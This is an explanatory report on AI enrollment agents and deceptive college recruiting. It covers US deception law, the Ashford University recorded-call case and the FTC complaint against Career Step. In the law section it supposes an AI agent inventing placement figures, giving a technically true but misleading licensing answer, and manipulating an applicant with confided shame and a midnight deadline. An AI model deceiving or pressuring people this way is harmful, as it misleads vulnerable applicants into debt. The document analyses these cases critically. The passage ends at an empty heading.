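# AI enrollment agents and deceptive recruiting: cases, experiments and safeguards

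## What AI enrollment agents are and which sales claims the law forbids

An AI enrollment agent is a software system that contacts prospective students or customers, or replies when they write, and tries to get them to enroll. Colleges use such agents, and so do companies that sell job training or insurance. Human recruiters used to do this work, often under softer titles such as admissions counselor or enrollment advisor. Some of them misled people about costs, jobs and financial aid, as decades of lawsuits and government findings document. Whether software given the same job would repeat these abuses, and which rules could prevent that, depends partly on how the sale works and partly on where US law draws the line between selling and deceiving.

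### The enrollment funnel

Marketers call the path from stranger to paying student a funnel because some people drop out at every step. It starts with an inquiry, when someone clicks on an advertisement and leaves a phone number to request more information. The college then texts or calls, finds out what the person wants and describes a program. If the person is still interested, they apply. In the United States, the applicant next fills in a federal financial aid form, receives an offer that may mix grants with loans, and signs for any loans. The student then attends a first class.

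Early in a term, a student can usually leave and owe little or nothing. After a date the college sets, the student owes tuition even if they leave. A seller who profits from enrollments therefore has a reason to stay in touch and discourage doubts until that date has passed.

Agents can already handle much of the first half of this path on their own. The business software company Salesforce describes the one it sells in *Learn About the Student Recruitment Agent*, a training page for its customers. The agent uses articles, files and web pages supplied by the college to answer questions, and it refers questions they do not cover to staff. It also books campus tours, creates the application record once the applicant confirms, sends reminders about missing documents and suggests ways to improve the application. Salesforce lists no task for the agent at the aid step or later, but an applicant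 can ask about loans in any chat, and the agent can answer if the college's articles cover them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, describes a system that divides the work differently in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* against the online training company Career Step. Starting in June 2022, a firm called Aktify texted people who had filled in Career Step's information form. When someone asked a question, Aktify's software picked the best fit among several replies that Career Step had approved in advance. When someone was free to talk, it placed the call and connected the person to a salesperson on commission. This kind of agent can deliver a false claim that its owner wrote but cannot make one up, while a language model that composes its own sentences can do both.

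### A purchase that is hard to check

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it expects little lying from sellers when a product is cheap, bought often, and easy for buyers to evaluate. A company that lies about its soap loses the next sale. A degree meets none of these conditions. Most people buy only one, so the college has no repeat sales to lose. They learn what the degree is worth only after they have paid for it, spent months or years in classes, and looked for work.

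Much of that money is borrowed. The Department of Education counted 42.7 million people who owed more than $1.6 trillion in federal student loans in April 2025. A student who drops out still owes the loan. Even a fairly cheap course can use up a student's aid. Career Step charged between $1,899 and $4,299 for a program, according to the FTC, and many of its customers could pay through military programs that provide up to $4,000. A soldier or military spouse who spends that $4,000 on a bad course cannot get it again.

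Many of the people colleges recruit through advertisements and phone calls are poor, returning to study after years of work, or the first in their family to try college. If their parents didn't go to college, they may have nobody to ask whether a school's credits will transfer except the recruiter, or now the AI agent, whose job is to persuade them to enroll.

### What counts as deception

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices by businesses, for-profit colleges included. Its 1983 statement boils deception down to three elements, which the FTC (2016) later restated in almost the same terms:

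1. There is a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides or does.

A claim can be "likely to mislead" even if the FTC finds no one whom it actually fooled. A claim that misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers is still deceptive. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. It gives the example of seriously ill people, who may be more open than others to exaggerated promises of a cure. By the same reasoning, the FTC would judge a pitch aimed at adults with no experience of college by how a reasonable adult without that experience would understand it.

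Materiality is seldom hard to prove in enrollment cases. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with information about cost or about whether a product does what it is meant to do. In the Career Step complaint, it also argued that information about job prospects is material because people routinely ask during enrollment how the training will affect their chances of finding a job.

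The FTC also judges the overall impression a sales pitch leaves, and a correct statement in the small print will not necessarily make up for a false one up front. A seller who uses deception to make first contact may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Enrollment agents mostly handle the early stages of recruiting, so a college cannot count on an accurate enrollment contract to make up for a false claim its agent texted three weeks earlier. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary people do not take it seriously. A claim like "the best decision you'll ever make" is probably safe.

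Colleges that take federal student aid are subject to a second test, which the Education Department enforces. Career Step takes no such aid, so this test does not apply to it. *Scope and special definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines a misrepresentation as any "false, erroneous or misleading statement" by the college, its representatives or a firm it has engaged for marketing, recruiting or admissions. A misrepresentation is substantial if the person who hears it could reasonably be expected to rely on it, or has reasonably relied on it, to his or her detriment. The FTC's test, by contrast, is whether the claim would sway a decision.

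The department's rule, published in the eCFR, covers false statements about the nature of a program, its charges and the employability of its graduates. For example, a school may not make false statements about refunds, or about the duty to repay a loan even if the student never finishes or never finds a job. It also may not inflate its job-placement rate by counting graduates it hired for a one-day job fair. The rule also covers omissions if a reasonable person would have considered the missing fact in deciding whether to enroll.

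The department can fine a college up to $58,328 per misrepresentation (the 2020 limit) and can cut off its access to federal aid. It has seldom used the fines. In *Protection and the Unseen*, Zibel (2020) reviewed the department's published list of fines for fiscal years 2010 to 2019 and found only one for misrepresentation, of $27,500. The list omitted a fine of nearly $30 million against Corinthian Colleges, a large for-profit chain. Even counting that one, the department issued few fines for a decade in which several large for-profit chains collapsed under investigation.

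### Why intent does not matter, and why that matters for software

Neither test requires intent to deceive, so a seller who meant no harm has no defense on that ground. The Education Department's definition includes "erroneous" statements, which can be honest mistakes. Evidence of intent can still make the FTC's case easier. For example, the agency presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended buyers to read it that way.

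In Career Colleges & Schools of Texas' *Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a long-running lawsuit against the department, two trade associations object that schools face liability "regardless of whether they intended to deceive". They blame a 2022 revision of the rules, which seems only partly right. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces a shorter wording of the same definition, without the added language on omissions, and it has no intent requirement either. Intent does matter in borrower defense, the separate rule under which a misled student can have a federal loan cancelled. The Fifth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the associations' case, noted that the 2019 version of that rule covered only knowing or reckless misstatements. Congress revived that version in 2025.

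The absence of an intent requirement matters especially for software. Suppose that a language model tells an applicant that 90 percent of graduates find jobs in their field, and that nothing in the college's material supports the figure. If the law required intent, the college could argue that nobody there chose to lie, and a court might have to decide whether the model "intended" anything. That argument fails under the two federal tests, because they consider the statement and its likely effect on a reasonable applicant. The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, so the invented figure would be a problem even if it happened to be correct.

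The FTC can act against a statement of opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it. It is unclear how that test would apply to an AI agent that texts, "I think you'd make a wonderful nurse." But the FTC can also act if the opinion misstates its basis or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact.

A college is still responsible if it buys the agent from a vendor. The department's definition covers contractors that do recruiting, an extension that the Postsecondary National Policy Institute (PNPI (2023)) traces to an earlier round of rulemaking. It also covers statements made "in writing, visually, orally, or through other means", which clearly includes text messages from a vendor's software.

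The strongest objection to liability without intent is the burden of keeping records. The Fifth Circuit accepted that schools would have to record virtually every written or oral communication with students. One school, ECPI University, told the court that it was expanding its systems for monitoring what hundreds of staff said. This is a real burden when staff talk to students by telephone, but a much smaller one when the seller is a program that can save every message it sends.

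### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

An invented example shows the limits of the legal tests. A home health aide asks the AI enrollment agent of an online college in another state whether its nursing degree will let her work as a registered nurse where she lives. It will not. Her state's nursing board does not accept the program, so she could not take the licensing exam there.

A truthful agent might answer, "Not where you live. Your state's board doesn't accept our program, so you couldn't take the exam there. You could take it in our state, if you were willing to move." It could also mention low tuition or evening classes, if the college has them. The law allows this kind of persuasion, which gives her true reasons to weigh for herself.

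A misleading agent might answer, "Our program has full approval from the state nursing board, and our graduates work in hospitals across the country." Every word could be true, but the board is the one in the college's state, and a student in another state will almost certainly think of hers. The answer is deceptive under the FTC's test because it creates a false belief about the one thing she asked. It also falls within the Education Department's rule, since the eCFR's *Nature of educational program or institution* lists misleading statements about whether a program qualifies a student to take a licensing exam.

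Now suppose that the agent gives the truthful answer word for word and then continues: "But on Monday you told me you're tired of being the one in your family who never finishes anything. The deadline is midnight. Don't start calling your sister about it. Just sign tonight." The deadline is real, because the college set it. The agent has stated nothing false and hidden nothing about the license. What it has done is take something that she confided and use it, together with the clock, to keep her from thinking. This is manipulation: influence that works through pressure, hurry or a person's weak spots and needs no false statement. (A made-up deadline would be simpler to deal with. It is a false claim, and the ordinary test for deception covers it.)

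The federal rule that comes closest to forbidding this is the eCFR's *Aggressive and Deceptive Recruitment Tactics or Conduct* (2022). It forbids colleges and their contractors from pressuring people into immediate decisions about enrollment or loans, discouraging them from consulting a family member or adviser, or taking unreasonable advantage of their inexperience with colleges and financial aid. The midnight deadline and the remark about the sister fit the first two prohibitions well. Using her shame fits the third less well, because shame about unfinished things is not inexperience with colleges, but the regulation's list is not exhaustive.

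Whether that rule currently binds anyone is unsettled. The government's online edition still included it in August 2026, but the career colleges' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) treats 2035 as the deadline for compliance, because Congress in 2025 delayed the 2022 borrower-defense rules for a decade. *Did the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Reinstate the Trump-Era BDR Rule* (2025), an analysis by Thompson Coburn, a law firm that advises colleges, explains that the clause imposing the delay names only one block of loan-cancellation rules, which does not include the recruitment rule. But a second clause restores any regulations "relating to borrower defense" as they stood in July 2020, before the recruitment rule existed, and a court could read that phrase broadly enough to include the recruitment rule. The Fifth Circuit has also criticized the rule, calling its standards vague and objecting that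 schools would be strictly liable under them.

The FTC also enforces a ban on unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, according to a summary by ANA (2025), the US advertisers' trade association. The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. Avoidance would be the difficulty in the home health aide's case, because she had the true answer about the license on her screen and could have closed the chat. The FTC would have to show that the pressure took that choice away from her in practice, which is much harder than pointing to a false sentence in a transcript.

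## Ashford University: what a sample of recorded recruiting calls showed

For its lawsuit against Ashford University, an online college, and Zovio, the company that owned it, California took a random sample from more than seven years of recorded calls and had an expert read the transcripts for statements likely to mislead. This produced an estimate of how often the deception happened, which recruiting cases seldom have. The case went to trial without a jury in November 2021. The judge ruled for the state in March 2022, and a state appeals court upheld nearly all of his ruling in February 2024.

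Zovio, which had never offered a degree, bought a small religious college in Iowa in 2005, according to the San Diego County Superior Court's *Statement of Decision* (2022). It wanted the college's accreditation because students can use federal aid only at an accredited school. It renamed the college Ashford and built it into an online university with more than 80,000 students at its peak. The students' average age was 35 to 37, and each year 55 to 76 percent of them received Pell Grants, which are federal grants for low-income students. A bachelor's degree cost between $40,000 and $60,000, and about a quarter of the students graduated.

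The state sued under two California statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. Like the federal tests, both cover statements that are likely to deceive, whatever the seller intended. The False Advertising Law also requires that the seller knew, or could have known with reasonable care, that the statement was misleading.

### The sales floor

Ashford expected its recruiters, whom it called admissions counselors, to phone hundreds of leads (people whose contact details the company had) a day. Managers warned those who fell behind that "someone can fill your chair." The company listed its lowest performers and fired the bottom 10 percent, based partly on enrollment numbers. California's *Complaint* (2017) also alleged daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly targets for calls, referrals, applications and students who started class.

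Executives testified that there were no quotas. Ashford University and Zovio's *Defendants' Proposed Statement of Decision*, a post-trial brief written as a ruling for the judge to sign, repeated this claim and cited the motto that Ashford drilled into its staff: student first, Ashford second, yourself last. One employee had objected to the motto in an exit survey, writing that if the company reprimands people who miss a quota, "the employee will always put herself first." The judge believed the former recruiters over the executives.

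It may not matter much whether anyone used the word "quota". Firing the bottom tenth is in one way harsher than a fixed target, because keeping the job then depends on how colleagues perform. If they start promising that credits will transfer, an honest recruiter can fall in the ranking even though their own numbers haven't changed. The judge did not make this argument, but it would explain why former recruiters described learning misleading lines from their teams' top performers.

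Ashford also trained recruiters to overcome "objections," the sales term for a customer's reasons for not buying, and one of its training documents was titled "Rebuttals." Former recruiters testified that they used half-truths and outright lies to do this. One of them, Eric Dean, said that recruiters built up a friendship with students and then used it almost as a weapon against them. Another, Lee Bennett, learned to pass callers who wanted to be nurses to the "perfect" counselor, who would try to enroll them even though Ashford had no nursing program. In 2020 the chief executive told staff to overcome the objections of students who wanted to withdraw because of COVID, including those with healthcare jobs or children at home.

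This training is a problem because many objections to enrolling are correct. For example, a caller may hesitate after correctly reading that the catalog lists no nursing degree.

Ashford's written rules forbade most of the deceptive statements its recruiters went on to make. New recruiters got twelve weeks of training, and guides titled "Say This, Not That" told them, for example, not to promise that aid would cover all costs. Recruiters knew the rules, but they also knew what got people fired, and the appeals court concluded that they "succumbed to the pressure and made deceptive statements" (quoted in Tushnet, 2024, *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling*).

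### Nine kinds of misrepresentation

Jerome Lucido, a college admissions expert hired by the state, found at least one misrepresentation in 126 of the sampled calls. The San Diego County Superior Court discussed the misrepresentations under nine headings. The examples below come from the calls and the trial testimony.

| Subject | What recruiters said | Why it misled | Sampled calls |
|---|---|---|---|
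| Becoming a teacher | "You get your teaching degree from us" | No state had approved any online Ashford degree for teaching | 10 |
| Becoming a nurse, social worker or drug counselor | Ashford is "perfect" for that goal | Ashford's degrees lacked the approval these licenses require | 7 |
| Amount of financial aid | You will get this grant, or a stipend, or pay nothing yourself | The recruiter had no award letter to go on | 17 on type or amount, 15 on stipends, 11 on out-of-pocket costs, 3 on what aid covers |
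| Debt | Payments "might be like $50 a month" | They could easily be several hundred dollars | 4 |
| Federal aid rules | The government subsidizes the interest on all loans | It does so only on some | 8 |
| Taking two classes at once | You can double up and finish in two years | Aid has a yearly limit, so a second class could cost over $1,000 in cash | 30 |
| Price of the degree | A price per "academic year" | An Ashford degree took five of these, not four | 12, plus 15 that left out books and fees, 4 with wrong prices, 2 with wrong comparisons |
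| Pace | This is a four-year program | At the eight classes a year one recruiter described, a student would be 24 credits short after four years | 27, plus 2 that called it accelerated |
| Transferring credits | "We'll make sure to apply that" | The registrar decided, no sooner than four weeks after enrollment | 39 on credits coming in, 4 on credits going out |

The counts add up to 210, so a typical misleading call contained more than one problem.

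The claims about licenses probably did the most damage to each person who believed them. Alison Tomko wanted to teach in Pennsylvania, and her recruiter told her an "interstate agreement" would carry her degree over. After graduating, she learned she needed another 60 to 90 credits before she could begin student teaching. She couldn't afford them, and she now draws blood for a living, a job that requires no bachelor's degree. Crystal Embry left a program that would have led to a teaching license because Ashford told her it offered the same one online.

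Only 17 of the counted problems were of this kind, but they may not have been rare among the people they could hurt. Lucido's sample covered everyone Ashford called, most of whom presumably had no plans to teach or nurse, and nobody measured how often recruiters misled those who did.

Far more often, recruiters made confident predictions about a caller's own situation, such as that a grant would come through or that old credits would count. Some of these predictions may have come true, but the recruiters had no basis for them, because other departments decided on aid and credits, usually later. More than 75 percent of students who received aid got their award letter after enrolling. For a third, it came after Ashford's three-week refund period had ended and they already owed tuition. Jessica Ohland's recruiter said that at least half of her 69 credits would transfer "no matter what." After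 finishing her first class, she found out that 20 had transferred.

This also seems to be the kind of misrepresentation a language model is most likely to repeat. When an applicant asks a personal question and the answer isn't in any document the model has, the model can easily produce a fluent, encouraging reply anyway.

### From 126 calls to 1.24 million

Bernard Siskin, a statistician working for the state, randomly sampled 2,234 of the 1,573,400 available phone calls between Ashford and its California students from January 2013 to April 2020. Many came from departments that had nothing to do with recruiting, so a document review firm picked out the 561 calls in which a recruiter discussed careers, costs, pace or credits. Siskin counted the other 1,673 as free of misrepresentations without having anyone check them, which can only have lowered his estimate of misleading calls. Lucido found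 that 126 of the 561 calls, or 22 percent, were misleading.

Siskin sampled one call in every 704.29 (1,573,400 divided by 2,234), so each of the 126 misleading calls in the sample represents about 704 calls in the whole set. This gives 88,742 misleading calls to Californians.

A different random sample would have given a somewhat different number. Siskin put the true figure between 75,097 and 102,386 with 95 percent confidence, a margin of about 13,600 either way. The usual formula for this margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), reproduces his result. With a share p of 126/561 and a sample size n of 561, it gives about 3.5 percentage points, or about 13,600 of the roughly 395,000 relevant calls that the sample implies.

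That calculation seems to treat the 395,000 as a known number, but it was an estimate from the same sample. Allowing for this widens the margin to about 15,000 either way. This makes no practical difference to the case, because even the bottom of the wider range is more than 73,000 misleading calls.

The steps from there to the national total rest on assumptions more than on sampling:

1. Ashford produced no recordings from March 2009 through December 2012. Siskin assumed that its recruiters made misleading calls at the same monthly rate in those years, about 1,008 a month, which adds 46,386.
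2. Ashford had kept and produced only its California calls. Californians made up 10.87 percent of its enrollment, so Siskin divided the California figures by 0.1087. The result is 1,243,099 misleading calls nationwide.

Only about 7 percent of those 1.24 million calls belong to the set that Siskin sampled. The rest are an extrapolation that assumes Ashford behaved the same way in earlier years and other states. This is plausible for other states, because Ashford trained its recruiters to speak to students the same way wherever they lived. The earlier years are harder to check, but the share of misleading calls changed little in the years with recordings. It was 25 percent before May 2014, 23 percent over the next three years and 19 percent after that, and Siskin found that the differences were not statistically significant. The state also offered a more cautious estimate of about 1.06 million,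 which divides by California's 12.74 percent share of Americans aged 18 to 50.

On appeal, the company said that its recruiters spoke to each of the supposed victims about half a dozen times on average, and that counting every call therefore overstated the violations. The appeals court disagreed, as Tushnet reports, because each counted call contained a deceptive statement of its own. The company's figure also has an awkward implication. Suppose that two of a person's six calls touched on the relevant topics and that each had a 22 percent chance of being misleading. The chance of hearing at least one misrepresentation would then be about 40 percent. If all six did, it would be nearly 80 percent. (This assumes that the calls were independent, which they surely weren't quite, since the same recruiter often made several of them.)

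### What Ashford's own monitoring found

Ashford's compliance department had been listening to calls for years. It filled in a scorecard for each call it reviewed, marking the recruiter's statements as compliant or not. According to Ashford University and Zovio, the department checked about 14,000 random calls a year, used software to search recordings for forbidden statements, and listened to more calls from recruiters with past violations. Even so, it scored less than 1 percent of all calls.

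Greg Regan, a forensic accountant hired by the state, reviewed the scorecards and found that 20.5 percent of those dealing with a topic relevant to the case recorded at least one non-compliant statement. The company objected that breaking an internal rule is different from deceiving someone. For example, the department had marked recruiters down on 2,938 scorecards for not asking the standard questions about eligibility for aid. The company's expert, marketing professor Jerry Wind, counted only the statements he considered relevant in a larger set of scorecards and arrived at 2.7 percent.

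The judge sided with Regan. The company had argued that some of his non-compliant scorecards only noted a "development opportunity", but the department had used that label for a recruiter who told a student that aid would cover the entire cost. The choice of topics had not inflated the figure, since the rate across all scorecards was higher, at 25 percent. The objection about eligibility questions has some merit, because a recruiter who forgets to ask one has not misled anybody. The 20.5 percent is best read as a rough check on Lucido's 22 percent. It is a valuable one because it came from Ashford's own staff, who had no reason to make the company look bad.

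Mystery shoppers gave the company a third warning. From 2012 to 2014, it paid a consulting firm, Norton Norris, to have testers pose as prospective students. In one 2014 report, the firm rated every call either "untruthful or unethical" or "incomplete or potentially misleading." It also found that nearly a third of recruiters guaranteed that credits would transfer, which a senior admissions executive described at trial as consistent with zero tolerance. Ashford then ended the program. The head of Norton Norris testified for the company that Ashford's admissions department was "one of the more compliant" his firm had worked with. If he was right, many of the other colleges were less compliant than Ashford.

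Monitoring had little effect because the company did little about the non-compliant calls it found. Nearly 1,000 recruiters had at least ten non-compliant calls each, and one had 94. Ashford promoted 87 recruiters who had made relevant non-compliant statements in at least half of their monitored calls. The official in charge of call monitoring wrote of "areas where the level of negligence is astonishing" but testified that he saw no need to act. A former recruiter, Wesley Adkins, said that when he got a bad scorecard, nobody asked him to call the student back with the correct information. Over time the compliance staff shrank from 32 people to 6.

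The company disciplined employees and fired some for lying. It also told the court that its compliance rate had risen from 75 percent in 2012 to 94.7 percent in 2018. The judge gave this some weight as a sign of effort. The 2018 rate is hard to reconcile with the sample, in which 19 percent of the relevant calls after May 2017 were misleading, though the company and Lucido were measuring slightly different things.

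### The dispute over the call review

The company conceded that some recruiters had made false statements, but called them isolated. It argued that management had a strong incentive to prevent them, since a college that loses its accreditation loses federal aid and most of its income. It mainly criticized Lucido's review, and several of its criticisms raised serious methodological concerns. Lucido knew who had hired him and had no written coding scheme. A colleague screened the transcripts and passed the suspicious ones to him, and he alone decided which were misleading, without listening to the recordings. No second reader judged the same transcripts independently to see how often the two would agree. The company also pointed out that the state had told Siskin to expect about 25 percent misleading calls, which is close to what Lucido found.

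Wind's review appeared more rigorous because his coders did not know the study's purpose, listened to the audio and followed objective criteria. They found problems in only 2 percent of calls.

The San Diego County Superior Court gave Wind's review little weight because of what he had told the coders to look for. They had to mark a call as not deceptive if the recruiter said an Ashford degree was all a student needed to become a teacher but also suggested checking with the state licensing board. The coders also did not have Ashford's prices, so they could not tell when a recruiter quoted a wrong one. Wind did not know what the degrees cost either. His method guarded against bias but would have missed much of what the state alleged.

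Lucido had handled mixed messages differently. He did not count a misleading statement if the recruiter clearly took it back during the call, but a vague suggestion to check elsewhere was not enough. The judge found that the state's prediction of 25 percent had affected only how many calls Siskin drew at the start. If the prediction had been wrong, the margin of error would have been wider and Siskin would have had to draw more calls.

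The company's other major complaint was that Lucido had ignored everything outside the call he was reading, including the catalog, the enrollment agreement and later conversations. The judge answered that under California law, separate written disclosures do not cure a misleading statement made on the phone. He added that in over a dozen calls, recruiters had discouraged people from reading the catalog. One told a caller not to click on the link to it because it was almost 300 pages long.

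The company also had favorable reports from an outside monitor. After it settled similar claims by the state of Iowa in 2014, Thomas Perrelli, a former Justice Department official, supervised its compliance for three years and reported no pattern or practice of misrepresentation. But in the sample from those same three years, Lucido judged 71 of 308 relevant calls misleading. The judge trusted Lucido more because Perrelli had used mostly junior lawyers and no statistician, had looked for a narrower range of misrepresentations, and had not included the underlying calls in his reports.

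The 22 percent figure seems to be a sound estimate of the share of relevant calls that an experienced admissions officer considers likely to mislead. The share that contained a lie would be lower, because Lucido did not separate falsehoods from omissions, and many of his cases were omissions, such as recruiters recommending doubling up without mentioning the extra cost. But a stricter definition would have to exclude most of the calls he counted to reach 2 percent. The company challenged the extrapolation again on appeal, but the appeals court noted that the company had not developed evidence at trial that it was invalid.

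### Eighteen dollars a call

The judge could impose up to $2,500 per violation under each of the two laws, and could apply both penalties to the same call. The maximum was therefore $5,000 for one misleading call and about $6.2 billion for 1,243,099 calls. The state asked for $75 million, or about $60 a call. The judge imposed $9 a call under each law, for a total of $22,375,782. The appeals court then subtracted a little under $1 million for calls that were too old to count under the False Advertising Law.

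California law requires a penalty for every violation but lets the judge decide the amount. The judge lowered it because of the company's compliance program, Perrelli's work, and a 2016 settlement with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) over private loans. The compliance program had also hurt the company's case, because its scorecards helped to prove that management knew about the deception.

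The fine worked out to $18 per misleading call, while an academic year at Ashford cost about $10,000. If one misleading call in about 555 brought in a student who would not otherwise have enrolled and who stayed for a year, the extra tuition matched the fine. This compares the fine with revenue rather than profit, and it leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. But Ashford brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a company that had known the penalty in advance could have treated it as a modest cost of doing business.

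The company called the fine unconstitutionally excessive because it was about a hundred times the $222,119 the state had sought for the nine students who testified. The appeals court rejected the comparison. The trial judge had refused to order restitution for students, although the Education Department later cancelled federal loans for many of them. He also declined to issue an injunction. By then, Ashford no longer existed, and Zovio had sold Ashford's assets to an affiliate of the University of Arizona in exchange for a share of future tuition.

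### The same job done by software

Molly McKinley, one of the former recruiters, needed the job's health insurance to pay for her epilepsy medication. Ashford University and Zovio cited this to suggest that the pressure she felt came from her own circumstances. But her need for insurance also shows why a threat of dismissal would put pressure on her. An AI enrollment agent has no such fear of losing its job, so if fear fully explained what happened at Ashford, replacing the recruiters with software would solve the problem.

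But the company also selected its staff. It removed people who enrolled too few students and promoted some who repeatedly misled callers, which can fill a sales floor with misleading recruiters even if none of them is afraid. A college can easily do the same to software by testing two versions of an agent and keeping the one that enrolls more people. If that version enrolls more because it says "your credits should transfer" where the other says "the registrar will decide", the college has selected for misrepresentation, possibly without anyone reading the messages.

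Errors would also spread differently with an AI agent. Ashford's recruiters were inconsistent, and most of the relevant calls in the sample contained nothing that Lucido objected to. A wrong fact in an AI agent's source material, however, can reach everyone who asks about it. Ordinary software caused a similar problem at Ashford on a small scale. The 2016 settlement required Ashford to take prospective students through an online cost tool that the CFPB had developed. The tool assumed four academic years where an Ashford degree took five, so it understated the cost by 20 percent each time.

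The remedy is faster too. Someone who corrects the number corrects it for every later conversation, whereas Ashford gave one recruiter the same corrective action twice although he already had about fifty non-compliant statements behind him. (An agent that composes its own sentences can still make new errors that no single correction will catch.)

The largest difference with an AI agent is in the evidence. Most of Siskin's 1.24 million calls were extrapolated because Ashford had no recordings to produce for the early years or for other states. A college that saves its agent's messages can check all of them, rather than a sample of under 1 percent, and can write to each person who received a wrong answer. It may not do either, though. Ashford promoted the offenders despite having scorecards, mystery shoppers and complaints from students.

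Lucido and Wind disagreed mainly about what counts as misleading, so a complete set of transcripts would not have ended their argument either. Anyone who programs a computer to audit an enrollment agent has to decide this in advance. If the program treats "check with your state board" as canceling out a false promise about a teaching license, the audit will find very little wrong.

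## Career Step: false job-placement rates and an AI texting service

Unlike Ashford, whose recruiters were all human, Career Step used software to start many of its sales conversations. The company trains people online for healthcare jobs such as medical billing and pharmacy work. The FTC sued it in July 2024, accusing it of deceiving students, many of them soldiers or military spouses. Career Step had already agreed to settle, and the FTC asked the court to approve the deal the day it filed the complaint, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. No judge or jury therefore tested the allegations. The complaint gives only the FTC's side, though it draws heavily on the company's own emails and figures.

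### What the software did

From June 2022, Aktify's software texted people who had asked Career Step for information, answered them with pre-approved replies and connected them to recruiters who worked on commission, whom Career Step called "Career Advisors." According to the FTC, the recruiters had to meet monthly quotas and could earn bonuses for signing up people with military ties, whose enrollment brought in government money.

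The FTC quoted only one of Aktify's replies, which told people that the Army would pay for their books and materials "up to $4,000 per fiscal year," and did not allege that it was false. The agency attributed no specific false statement to the software and did not sue Aktify. Its examples of false claims came from Career Step's website, emails and articles, and from recruiters on the phone. Those claims went back to at least 2019, three years before Career Step began using Aktify. The FTC's announcement of the case accurately listed "AI technology" among Career Step's means of persuasion, but a reader could easily conclude from it that a chatbot had lied about jobs.

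Aktify probably contributed mainly by getting more people on the phone with recruiters. According to a product listing on SourceForge, its agents will pursue an "unlimited number of unresponsive leads," including people a sales team would otherwise ignore. An enrollment agent whose messages are all true can still cause more people to be misled if it connects them with recruiters who mislead. The FTC did not say how many calls Aktify set up.

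### The placement rate

Career Step claimed on its website that "84% of graduates get jobs in their field." In emails, recruiters put the figure at 88, 90 or 94 percent. When one student asked to cancel, her recruiter persuaded her to stay by telling her the company was still placing 94 percent of its medical transcriptionists.

The only support for these figures was an optional survey, which Career Step sent only to people who had finished their program. The FTC worked through the numbers for those who enrolled in 2020:

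| | People | Share of everyone who enrolled | Share of those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 9,330 | 100% | |
| Finished | 2,126 | 23% | 100% |
| Answered the survey | 505 | 5% | 24% |
| Had a job | about 172 | 2% | 8% |

The last row is an estimate. Career Step had acknowledged that 34 percent of those who answered the question "Are you employed?" said yes, and the FTC applied that share to the 505 (0.34 × 505 ≈ 172). These 172 people did not necessarily get work through the course. The question covered jobs in any field, and the company conceded that some of these people may have had ties to their employers beforehand.

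Career Step also claimed that "most learners" were employed in their field. It had no basis for this, because more than three quarters of them never finished and so never received the survey.

The 84 percent claim is about graduates only, so it takes a little more work to check. Of the 2,126 people who finished, 1,621 did not answer, and nobody knows how many of them found jobs. If none did, the employment rate was 8 percent. If all of them did, it was (172 + 1,621) ÷ 2,126, which happens to be 84 percent. For this group, then, the advertised rate could be right only if every single person who ignored the survey had a job, and all the jobs were in the right field. The higher rates that recruiters quoted for graduates in general would be impossible. (The match with 84 seems to be a coincidence. Career Step was already using the figure in 2019, and the FTC did not show how the company had arrived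 at it.)

In a consumer alert, the FTC wrote that only about 8 percent of the students who completed a program "found employment." The FTC mistakenly counted everyone who didn't answer the survey as unemployed. The 8 percent figure is the approximate share of these students who told Career Step they had a job.

The true rate was probably in between, and well below 84 percent. Career Step reported a graduate employment rate of 43 percent and a completion rate of 13 percent for the year before October 27, 2022, in a registration filing with the state of Utah. If both rates held for the same group of students, fewer than 6 in 100 enrollees would have finished and found work.

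### What the company knew

In September 2020, a Career Step recruiter told a customer that 86 percent of honors graduates had a job shortly after graduation. A compliance specialist at the company objected: "We can't do any job placement or pass rates. Our information is not concrete."

The chief financial officer also understood how the rate was calculated, and explained to the chief executive that if the company sent out 100 surveys, 10 people responded and 6 of those had found a job with the help of the training, the placement rate would be 60 percent. In October 2020 the officer admitted that the data was "biased to completers who respond," but argued that if the real rate were very bad, angry customers would be attacking the company on the Better Business Bureau's website and on Trustpilot, a review site.

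This argument is weaker for Career Step than it is in general, even though bad products do tend to attract bad reviews. The company was offering students up to three free months of course access for posting reviews on those two sites and Google. The FTC pointed out that these students were still taking their courses and had not yet had a chance to be disappointed by the job search, so their reviews could not have revealed a bad placement rate. Career Step told students to disclose the free months, but it rewarded many who hadn't.

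The employment claims continued after these warnings. As at Ashford, compliance staff found the false statements and management left them in circulation.

### False promises in the approved scripts

Many of the alleged falsehoods, such as those about Career Step's ties to employers, did not involve placement rates. The company displayed the logos of CVS and Walgreens under the words "Our Trusted Employer Network," but its agreements with them covered only externships (periods of practical training). Recruiters told people that the company had 16,000 employers or 50,000 partnerships. Two healthcare companies did have a first option to hire students who trained with them, but Career Step could name only 11 students who worked at either one, and two of those said they had already worked there.

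Students in many programs could not finish without an externship, and recruiters promised to arrange one. To qualify, students had to complete the coursework, score at least 85 percent on the final exam, and pass a background check and a drug test, among other steps. Career Step then offered them a single place within 150 miles. It placed 9 percent of eligible students in 2020, 8 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022.

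Some recruiters made these promises up themselves, but others were following approved wording that was itself misleading. An email template for the pharmacy program described the externship as 200 hours "that we set up for you!" Call scripts included a promise that students could finish in as little as four to six months, but the median time for people who enrolled in 2020 and finished was 435 days. Another template, sent to more than 2,500 people, included the claim that "our graduates find jobs shortly after graduation."

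### The settlement

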